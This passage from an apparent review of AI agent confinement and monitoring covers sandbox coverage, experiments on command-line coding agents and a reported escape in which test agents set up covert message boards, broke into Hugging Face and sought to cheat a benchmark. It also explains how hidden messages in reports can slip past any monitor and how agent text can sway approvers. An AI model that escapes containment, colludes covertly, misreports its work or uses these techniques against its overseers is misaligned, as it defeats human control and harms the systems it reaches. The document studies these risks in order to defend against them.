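| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The gate therefore covers 73% of the paths, or 88% excluding the ten that Son regards as needing no check. The functions of the six remaining calls matter more than either percentage. These calls are put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg, and they include one pair for writing and reading stored values and another for sending and receiving messages. Each pair supplies the M and the R of a channel if two agents can reach the same values or each other's messages. Son plans to gate all six calls at a later milestone.

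Read-only calls may also need a check. They can't damage anything, but an agent can receive information through a read if another agent can change what the call returns. Son excludes collusion between agents through shared memory from the paper's scope because the gate examines what each call is meant to do, not the data that agents share.

The count of 18 functions is the most trustworthy part of the table because the system enforces the list. It won't load an agent's program that references any other function. The list is therefore complete, assuming that the compiler that isolates the agents has no bugs. Designers of other systems could copy this approach, which doesn't require anyone to think of every path.

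### Thirteen experiments on command-line agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They judged that 11 exist in agents in essentially the same form and that 65 are missing. This kind of comparison can reveal protections that nobody thought to build, which a list drawn from known attacks would miss.

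Most of those verdicts come from documentation and analysis. To test 25 of them, Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three agents that developers run from a command line to work on their files. All three agents used the same underlying model. Every run started in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with no internet access. The researchers tested several permission modes, including the most permissive, called "bypass".

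In *scripted* runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In *real-model* runs, which the researchers usually repeated five times, the model chose the actions. They judged the results by examining the container afterwards, without relying on what the tools reported.

| What the experiment tested | Main result |
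|---|---|
| Writing outside the working folder | Gemini CLI's file tool refused even in bypass mode, but a shell command reached the same place under all three agents |
| Contacting an internal computer | The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address; shell commands got through under all three |
| Changing the agent's own settings | All three agents could do it in bypass mode |
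| Using a model as the permission monitor | The two monitors blocked the action in all ten simulated failures and approved 44 of 45 harmless actions |
| Keeping notes for later sessions | All three agents loaded the notes in the next session, and deleting a note left a copy in the session record |
| Resuming a session | The agents did not restore the earlier permission mode, but a scheduled task survived in Claude Code |
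| Two writers changing one file | Only Claude Code's own writing tool rejected a change based on an outdated copy |
| Giving the agent a false time | The agents were not misled by a false date in a file in any of 30 runs, but accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 |
| Protecting the session record | Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own records, and all three loaded a forged entry as if the user had written it |
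| Fetching outside content | The content stayed in the session record after the task in all 15 runs |
| Cleaning up after a task | Ordinary inspection found no leftover data in files or processes |
| Controlling tasks and sub-agents | Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task that was still running, and a sub-agent could fake the sender of its report in Codex CLI |
| Limiting memory and protecting secrets | No agent offered a memory limit, and one process could read another's secrets if both belonged to the same user |

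The first experiment shows that a check can work correctly without preventing the action it was meant to block. In all five real-model runs with Gemini CLI, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The developers had attached the check to one tool, but everything outside the working folder needed protection. In those four runs, an operator who read only the file tool's log would have seen a refusal and concluded that the protection had worked. KAIROS avoids this particular mistake by checking at the boundary of a virtual machine.

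The results on notes, schedules and session records undermine Lampson's most basic precaution. He could assume that a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next, but these agents keep a great deal because their users want them to remember earlier work. An agent that reads something confidential today can therefore send it to itself in a note and use it next week, when the monitor may be applying a different policy.

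Some of the reassuring results come from the model's habits, and the next model may behave differently. In all 99 valid real-model runs in which another writer had changed a file, the model preserved that change, usually because it read the file again first. The agent in Claude Code never tried to contact the internal computer, although nothing would have stopped its shell commands.

The experiments cover one model and particular versions of three products. Five successes in five runs are also consistent with a true rate as low as 57%, so the real-model results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The scripted results don't have this sampling problem. Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the researchers had predicted from documentation, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 existed in a weak form although the researchers had believed them missing.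 An analyst relying on documentation alone would have been right about most of the mechanisms, but wrong or vague about nine.

### A theorem that assumes isolation

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof shows the call will respect agreed constraints, such as a budget. The paper's main theorem is that the constraints hold at every moment, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits.

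The theorem has four premises. The proof checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as specified, and the Airlock's own supervisory steps must respect the constraints. The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy: the model of each tool must cover every state the system could reach while the tool runs, including any state the agent could bring about without going through the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an isolation assumption, so that designers can justify the models once and rely on them for every agent. The agent must affect the system only through calls that the Airlock selects from its requests. The assumption has three parts:

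- Nothing else the agent does, through files, network connections, shared memory, messages to other processes or any other channel, changes the protected system or the outside world that the contract concerns.
- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call.
- What happens during the call does not depend on the agent's computation or internal state.

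Suppose an agent that isn't isolated has a budget of €2,000, and the Airlock's ledger shows €900 spent. The agent finds the card details and pays €1,500 directly. Actual spending is now €2,400, but the ledger still shows €900, and the Airlock will keep accepting valid proofs about a ledger that no longer matches the account. A more cautious model of the payment tool can't fix this, because the agent paid without using the tool.

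If the ledger did record direct payments, the model would have to include them, and with them a possible overspend during every call. The agent could then never prove that any call was safe, so the system would stay within budget only by doing nothing.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine with no network route except, if the contract allows it, one to the company that serves the model. This is sensible, but somebody still has to check that the container has no other way out. The third part of the assumption is especially demanding if read literally, since an agent's computing can slow a machine it shares with the tools.

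The theorem is still valuable because it reduces a vague worry about what agents might do to a few premises that engineers can examine. But complete mediation is one of those premises, so the theorem doesn't prove it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves complete mediation to whoever deploys its scheme for approving high-risk actions.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

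In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in a technical report the following month. The tests measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

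The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access. Some of them needed software packages, so OpenAI let them install these from an internal copy of a package service, Artifactory. OpenAI had recognised the internet as a channel and put this service between it and the agents, but did not expect the agents to use the service to talk to each other.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
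|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an arbitrary file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file; others soon find such notes and add their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test |
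| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down, and responders discover that agents have gained administrator access |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, withdraws the shared login from new research jobs and restricts the requests that agents can make |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board, this time in the names of folders |
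| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. When OpenAI cleaned up its own package service, it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

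The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

The agents' internet access and their message board had different causes. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service, including some that nobody had known about. A list of channels would not have revealed those flaws. They fall under Anderson's other requirements, that a monitor be tamperproof and small enough to verify, and a large commercial package service is hard to verify.

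The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to use the first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to the service and read from it. A monitor that checked every request against the agents' permissions would have allowed the notes. In Lampson's terms, confined programs were calling a program that was neither confined nor trustworthy. In Kemmerer's matrix, file contents would have had both an M and an R for every agent.

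A matrix would probably also have included folder names, an obvious attribute of any service that stores files. After the repairs of 5 and 6 July, agents could still change and read those names, and by 8 July they were using them to pass messages. This is easy to see in hindsight, and the responders had reason to focus elsewhere because they were dealing with a compromised server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not then know that the message board existed or how much it mattered.

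Failing to find the channel in advance was therefore only part of the problem. Staff noticed the messages around 26 May, two weeks after the first note, and again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the channel stayed open both times. Even after a channel is found, closing it takes someone who understands its importance and has the authority to act.

The agents were also getting better at finding channels. OpenAI's later review of the research model's training found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate when their official collaboration tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The agents that started the second message board had been in training while the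 first one was open. A list of channels that was adequate for one version of a model may therefore miss channels that the next version finds, even if nobody changes the system around it.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from these research containers. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing the details of the incident.

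Removing the service was the most thorough of these changes because it closed every channel through the service, including any that nobody had listed. The July repairs could close only the channels that responders knew about. But with the service removed, agents also lose whatever it was useful for.

OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. The August plan had still allowed high-risk jobs to use a cached internet service where specific work required it. If agents share such a cache and one agent's requests affect what another can fetch or how quickly, the cache needs its own matrix.

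## Can a monitor that reads every message stop hidden ones?

OpenAI closed a whole set of channels by removing its package service. The laboratory can't remove the agent's weekly report, because the operator needs it to decide whether to keep the agent running. The monitor reads every word of the report, so mediation is complete, but it may still miss a message hidden in the report for another agent that reads the archive.

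### The prisoners' problem

Cryptographers have studied this situation since 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. They share a key that the warden doesn't have, and they must hide their plans in letters that look innocent. In the laboratory, the monitor is the warden and the two agents are the prisoners.

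Anderson and Petitcolas write in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998) that the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles but not their location, so each country needed to know whether the other's equipment could secretly send more than the agreed data.

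*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how a sender can hide information from a monitor that reads every message. The host country decrypts each message before forwarding it and confirms that it contains exactly the expected reading. But if two different encrypted forms decrypt to the same reading, the sender can give the receiver one extra bit by choosing between them, even though the host's check was correct.

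In this scheme, hiding bits in a message weakens its protection against forgery. One of Simmons's examples has 48 bits of data and 16 bits that prove the message is genuine, so a forger has one chance in 65,536 of guessing an acceptable message. If the sender uses 4 of the 16 bits for a hidden message, the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096. In the digital signature schemes that Simmons examined, hiding a message doesn't weaken this protection. About a third of the transmitted bits have no other use, so the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

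A *passive* warden only reads the letters, while an *active* warden may also change them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe how wartime censors deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask which it was. If the exact word was a signal, the censor had destroyed it without knowing what it meant.

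### Reviewers who look at pictures

People make poor passive wardens when they can't perceive the hidden data. Kurak and McHugh demonstrated this in *A Cautionary Note on Image Downgrading* (1992), which concerned the release of images from classified computer systems. A reviewer would check on a screen that an image showed nothing secret. Kurak and McHugh found that someone could add data to the image beforehand without visibly changing it, then extract the data after the reviewer had approved its release. According to *The information hiding homepage*, the added data could be another picture that was supposed to stay secret.

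Software can detect some hidden data that human reviewers miss. Anderson and Petitcolas note that an alert third party can easily detect and remove data hidden by the simplest of these methods, even though it is invisible to the eye. So the fact that human reviewers fail doesn't prove that a better monitor would fail too.

### How well could the best reader do?

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a statistical test. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and Q the distribution of messages that have something hidden in them. The warden sees a message and must decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy,

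D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

The warden can make two kinds of error. Let α be the probability of a false alarm on an ordinary message, and β the probability of missing a hidden one. A detector turns a message into a yes or a no, and no such processing can increase the relative entropy. Every detector, from a bored censor to the most capable AI model, must therefore satisfy

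α log₂ (α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, then β = 1 − α, so the warden flags messages with hidden content as often as ordinary ones. If the warden never raises a false alarm, its miss rate β is at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, it misses at least 93% of messages with hidden content. Accepting false alarms on 5% of ordinary messages lowers that minimum only to about 83%.

The warden can do better over time if the sender hides something in every message and the imitation of ordinary messages is imperfect. For n independent messages and no false alarms, the minimum falls to 2^(−nε). For the laboratory's weekly reports, this gives the following lower limits on the chance that the monitor still hasn't noticed anything:

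| ε per report | After 1 report | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 69.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 2.7% | Practically zero |

These limits apply to a warden who knows both distributions, and a real monitor would usually miss more. Cachin warns that the theory's value depends on how accurately P describes real messages. If ordinary letters consisted of random bits, an encrypted letter would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

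The size of an alteration doesn't by itself determine whether the warden can detect it. In one of Cachin's examples, ordinary messages always contain an even number of ones, and a careless sender's altered messages always contain an odd number. The sender changes at most two bits of a long message, but the warden can catch every altered message.

P describes what the agent would write, given that week's events, if it had nothing to hide. Estimating P is particularly difficult for the laboratory because the monitor can use only earlier reports, which the same agent wrote. If the agent has been hiding messages since its first week, the monitor's baseline for ordinary reports includes them.

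### Hidden messages that no practical reader can detect

In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced Cachin's warden, who has unlimited computing power, with one who has only a realistic amount. They then proved that a sender can hide messages from any such warden under four assumptions:

- **Ordinary messages are unpredictable.** Whatever has come before, every possible next piece of the message has a probability below one half.
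- **Standard cryptography works.** More exactly, there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- **The sender and receiver share a secret key.**
- **The sender can sample ordinary messages perfectly.** It can produce as many independent examples as it likes of what an ordinary next piece would be.

The sender only sends messages it could ordinarily have sent, and uses the key to choose among them. The choice looks random to anyone without the key. If it were truly random, the messages would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. So a warden who could tell the sender's messages from ordinary ones could also tell the cryptographic function's output from true randomness, which the second assumption rules out.

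The proof holds even if the warden chooses the hidden messages and compares the results with as many ordinary messages as time allows. A monitor that could reliably detect every hidden message by reading would therefore also defeat the cryptography that protects the laboratory's bank transfers. Hopper and colleagues also prove the converse, that secure steganography is possible only if one-way functions exist.

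Under these assumptions, a monitor that flags one ordinary report in twenty will also flag about one in twenty reports that carry a hidden message. Making the monitor more intelligent doesn't help, because the information it would need isn't in the text.

The third assumption is stronger than necessary. A later paper, von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography*, describes a way for two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret to send each other hidden messages. The laboratory therefore can't prevent hidden messages by keeping its agents apart before it deploys them.

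Hopper and colleagues consider the fourth assumption the weakest point of their constructions. A person can't write many independent versions of the same email, and a real warden could exploit this. Software that generates text comes closer to meeting the assumption. For current language models, the argument is mainly theoretical. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that, under strong assumptions about what the agents share, sufficiently capable agents could communicate in ways a passive monitor can't detect in practice.

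The theorem describes what an ideal sender could do, but many senders will be careless. OpenAI's staff noticed the notes that agents had left in the package service, so reading messages has some value. The theorem also concerns a warden who sees only the messages, and a monitor that can watch the agent compose its report has more evidence.

### Leaving the sender no choice

The laboratory has the most control over the first assumption because it can decide how much freedom the agent has in writing a report. If only one message is acceptable, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the agent can't hide anything in its choice of message.

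*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) applies this idea to games such as poker. People can play these games over a network without a trusted dealer if their computers exchange cryptographic messages. The messages must contain random values to keep the cards secret. This gives cheats a new way to collude, because two of them could choose their "random" values to tell each other what they hold.

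Their solution has two phases. In the first, the players generate all the randomness they will need, partly by exchanging sealed envelopes. Cheats can pass hidden messages at this stage, but nobody has any cards yet, so they learn nothing they couldn't have discussed before the game. In the second phase, the cards are in play. The players still can't detect hidden messages, so they prevent them by accepting only one message for any given move at each step. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

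Cheats can still signal through the game's own moves, such as betting or folding in poker, because the protocol has to allow them. The method also doesn't cover physical signals, such as coughing or carefully timing a message, and it works only for finite games whose moves are public. Lepinski and colleagues point out that no such protocol exists for a variant of poker in which the other players learn how many cards someone replaces but not which ones.

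### Replacing the sender's choices

An active warden can leave the sender free to choose and then replace the choice with a fresh one. ElGamal encryption, a widely known method, shows how this can work without the warden reading the message. Let g and h be public numbers. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ). A dishonest sender could hide information in the choice of r. The warden picks another random number s, multiplies the first part by gˢ and the second by hˢ, and forwards

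(gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ).

The receiver still decrypts this to m. But the addition is done in a finite system, where r + s wraps around like hours on a clock, so the sum is uniformly random whatever r was, and anything hidden in r is lost.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti used this principle in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008) to avoid sealed envelopes, which have no good digital equivalent. All messages pass through a mediator that re-randomises them. Their motivating example is a US Federal Communications Commission auction of radio frequencies. Bidders in an earlier auction had found clever ways to signal to each other despite the rules.

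A dishonest mediator could let the bidders collude, but the protocol would still keep the bids private and the result correct, provided the mediator shows everyone the same public keys. Alwen and colleagues note that a participant can also signal by choosing when to abandon the protocol. Their definition allows for this signal, and the mediator doesn't remove it.

Some special arrangement of this kind is unavoidable. Alwen, Katz and colleagues explain in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* that if one-way functions exist, no protocol with a reasonable degree of privacy can be collusion-free in the standard communication model.

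A *reverse firewall* protects a single user whose computer may be working for someone else. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), place it between the computer and the outside world, where it may modify messages in both directions. It must satisfy three conditions:

1. If the computer works properly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol.
2. If the protocol is secure on an honest computer, it stays secure behind the firewall however the computer behaves.
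3. The computer can't leak information through the firewall. In the formal test, an adversary designs a corrupt computer and tries to tell it apart from an honest one when both sit behind the same firewall.

The firewall holds none of the user's secrets. A user can place several firewalls from different suppliers in a row, and security holds if at least one works correctly. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also give a general way to convert any protocol into one that has the same function and whose firewalls stop leaks to an eavesdropper.

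They also prove a limit for commitment schemes, in which a sender locks in a value and reveals it later, as in a sealed bid. Because the scheme must deliver the value the sender chose, no firewall can both let it work and stop the sender from using that value to leak information. Their model leaves out timing, although they say a real firewall would have to control it, for example by forwarding each reply after a fixed delay.

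Ordinary prose has no part like r that the warden can replace while provably preserving the rest. A warden might therefore prefer small changes, which can be enough to defeat simple methods of hiding messages. Anderson and Petitcolas randomly deleted or duplicated about one sound sample in 500 in recordings of classical music. Neither they nor their colleagues could hear a difference, but the changes disrupted a typical scheme for marking audio.

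Hopper and colleagues show that a warden who is allowed to replace every message with a new ordinary one destroys all hidden information, but that a better sender can survive small changes. Suppose the warden must stay close to the original, for instance by altering no more than 1% of it, and the altered message has only a probability δ of being confused with an unrelated ordinary one. The sender can then repeat each hidden bit n times to reduce the chance of misreading it to about δⁿ. For δ = 1/4 and n = 10, that is about one in a million. They consider their most general construction impractical, but it proves that light editing can't be relied on to stop every sender.

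### The weekly report, part by part

Suppose the agent's report has twelve routine sentences about the week's orders, a spending total, a paragraph on three supplier problems and a recommendation about one contract. The agent can word each routine sentence in eight equally good ways and put the sentences in any order. It picks the three problems from a list of twenty that all deserve a mention. If the agent makes these choices freely and independently, and the reader can recognise each one, the report can carry about 82 hidden bits:

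| What the agent chooses | Number of options | Bits | What would remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the routine sentences | 8 for each of 12 | 36.0 | Fixed fields, or complete rewording |
| Order of the routine sentences | 12! | 28.8 | Sorting by order number |
| Format of the spending total | 4 | 2.0 | Copying the total from the accounts |
| Which problems to mention | 1,140 | 10.2 | Listing all twenty |
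| Boxes of pipette tips ordered, from 40 to 47 | 8 | 3.0 | A fixed order quantity |
| Advice to renew, renegotiate or end the contract | 3 | 1.6 | Removing the recommendation |

The first three remedies place almost no burden on the laboratory and remove about 67 bits, or 82% of the total. The remaining 15 or so bits lie in the report's meaning, so a faithful rewording preserves them. Even a few bits may be enough to do serious harm, and the remaining content may also persuade the operator openly.

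Accurate data don't solve the problem, as the pipette tips show. The monitor can copy the number of boxes straight from the accounts, so that the agent can't control how the report describes it, but the agent chose that number when it placed the order. If any number from 40 to 47 would have been reasonable, a true report of the purchase still conveys three bits chosen by the agent.

The laboratory could close the fourth channel by listing all twenty problems, but then the operator would have to work out which ones matter. The agent's selection is useful because it depends on the agent's judgement, which is also why the monitor can't predict it.

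Removing the wording is also harder than the table suggests. Rewording removes all trace of the original wording only if any two reports with the same meaning produce the same output, or the same probabilities for each possible output. Replacing some words with synonyms doesn't achieve this. A safer design would extract the facts into fixed fields and write a new report from those fields alone.

Somebody then has to decide which differences in wording change the meaning. "The freezer may be failing" and "the freezer is probably failing" could be the same warning phrased two ways, or they could express different degrees of confidence that the operator needs to know about. The agent can use the difference to send a hidden signal if the fields preserve it, but discarding it gives the operator a less informative warning.

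The rewriting program must also be trusted more than a reverse firewall. A firewall that correctly re-randomises an ElGamal ciphertext can't change the plaintext m, and a protocol that is secure without the firewall doesn't rely on it for security. A program that rewrites prose can change a report that a freezer is failing into one that says it is working, so the program becomes part of the monitor and Anderson's requirements apply to it. A set of fixed fields can be small enough to verify, but a language model that paraphrases freely can't.

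## Can an operator's approval count as mediation?

The operator is the main reader of the weekly report and also approves or refuses the agent's requests. Designers often rely on such a person to decide cases that written rules don't cover, as KAIROS can with the cases it defers. The operator is then both part of the monitor and someone the agent communicates with.

### Anderson's three requirements, applied to a person

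Anderson required that a monitor always be invoked. An approval prompt covers only the actions that trigger it, and users often let agents skip it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of the company's coding agent had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script.

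Even when a prompt appears, someone has to read it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of whether people check what they approve. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study and did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

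The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people may do better with their own files. Low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions as well, because the stakes did not change, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Surveys suggest that people behave similarly in their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they are short of time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least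 one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or similar problems did this more often, perhaps because heavy users see more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative.

The requirement that a monitor be tamperproof is even harder to meet, because an agent's messages are meant to change what the operator believes. Informative and misleading reports both do this, and they arrive through the same channel.

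No one can verify an operator by the complete analysis that Anderson wanted, either. The laboratory could instead plant bad requests and count how many the operator refuses. If the operator refused all 300, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the operator misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. The testing would take more than a year at one request per working day, and it would not measure how often the operator misses kinds of bad requests that the testers had not thought of.

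Under Lampson's transitivity rule, anyone a confined program calls must be trusted or confined too, so the laboratory must either trust the operator or confine them. It surely trusts the operator's intentions, but the rule also requires that the operator not help the agent by mistake. Confining the operator has been seriously proposed, although it sounds absurd.

### Endorsement

Under strict noninterference, nothing the agent does could affect what the laboratory buys, so the agent would be useless. Practical systems therefore allow **endorsement**, a decision to treat information or a request from an untrusted source as trusted. When the operator approves an order, the payment system handles it as the laboratory's own, although an untrusted agent wrote it. The counterpart for secrets is *declassification*, a decision to release confidential information.

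Both decisions are exceptions to noninterference, and an attacker can try to exploit them. Zdancewic and Myers proposed a limit called *robust declassification*. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains that, under this limit, if the attacker cannot learn a secret with one attack, no other attack will reveal it. To achieve this, designers must prevent the attacker from influencing either the data released or the decision to release it.

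The same condition makes sense for approvals. An untrusted party must not influence what gets approved, and this again applies to both the content and the decision.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user approves sending a file with the wrong content. The user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report file. When the agent asks permission to send the file, the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the user approves, thinking the file contains totals.

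The part about the decision can fail even if the request is exactly what it seems. Let r be the request, f the facts that reach the operator from sources outside the agent's control, and m the agent's own text. If D is the operator's decision, the condition requires that

D(r, f, m) = D(r, f, m′)

for any two texts m and m′. Suppose the agent asks to buy a freezer for €1,900. It can write that the old freezer is failing, or that the old one has become noisy. If the operator approves the purchase after the first text and refuses it after the second, the agent has influenced the decision. When the agent writes the whole summary, the operator has no f to compare with m, and the agent's text is the only basis for the decision.

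Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because the agent may be the only one to have noticed that the freezer is failing. In a workable version, the operator could check the freezer's temperature record because of the agent's text, but would have to base the decision on the record. The agent would still influence which records the operator checks.

*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) shows that endorsement is difficult to fit into the theory. Earlier definitions of robust declassification forbade endorsement. The definition in this paper allows some, but it does not apply to programs that endorse values an attacker may have influenced and then release them. An operator who approves the agent's message to a supplier endorses and releases such a value, so the definition does not cover that approval.

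Cecchetti and colleagues add a condition on endorsement. Under this condition, *transparent endorsement*, nobody should endorse information that its supplier could not have seen. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids through an auctioneer. Bob cannot read Alice's bid as it passes through the system, but his software can add one to it and submit the result, so he wins every time without learning what she bid. Earlier languages for controlling information flow accepted this program. Transparent endorsement rules it out because the auctioneer endorses a bid built from a secret that Bob could not see.

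A similar problem could arise in the laboratory if the operator privately checks orders above €500 more closely. If the agent's software can use that figure, it can keep every order at €499, and the operator's approvals will provide less oversight than the operator thinks.

Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together make up *nonmalleable information flow*. Cecchetti and colleagues built a programming language that enforces it by checking labels on data before the program runs. Checking in advance matters because a violation may show up only in a comparison of four runs, and a monitor observes only one. A laboratory could use such a language for the software that carries requests and reports. But it could not label the operator's beliefs, so the proof would cover information only until it reached the operator's screen.

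### How much can a model's text change people's minds?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion in 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that had been told to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group.

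Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, but they also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims and was no more persuasive. An operator who checks every statement in the weekly report would therefore catch false claims, but could still be persuaded by a large number of carefully selected true ones.

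Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn large bonuses. Models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the gap was 4.1 points.

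### From opinions to approvals

An operator who approves an order is making a decision rather than rating a statement, so a change in their confidence affects the outcome only if it changes that decision. Suppose the operator's confidence in a request runs from 0 to 100, they approve at 50 or above, and the agent's text adds 10 points. The text changes the decision only if their confidence would otherwise have been between 40 and 50. That is one request in ten if requests are spread evenly over the scale, and almost none if nearly all requests are obviously fine or obviously bad. But an agent that chooses its requests could aim for the borderline cases.

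Experiments that measure behaviour suggest the relationship is more complicated than this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, in two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not. An operator who approves nearly everything is probably more like the existing supporters, who needed only prompting to act.

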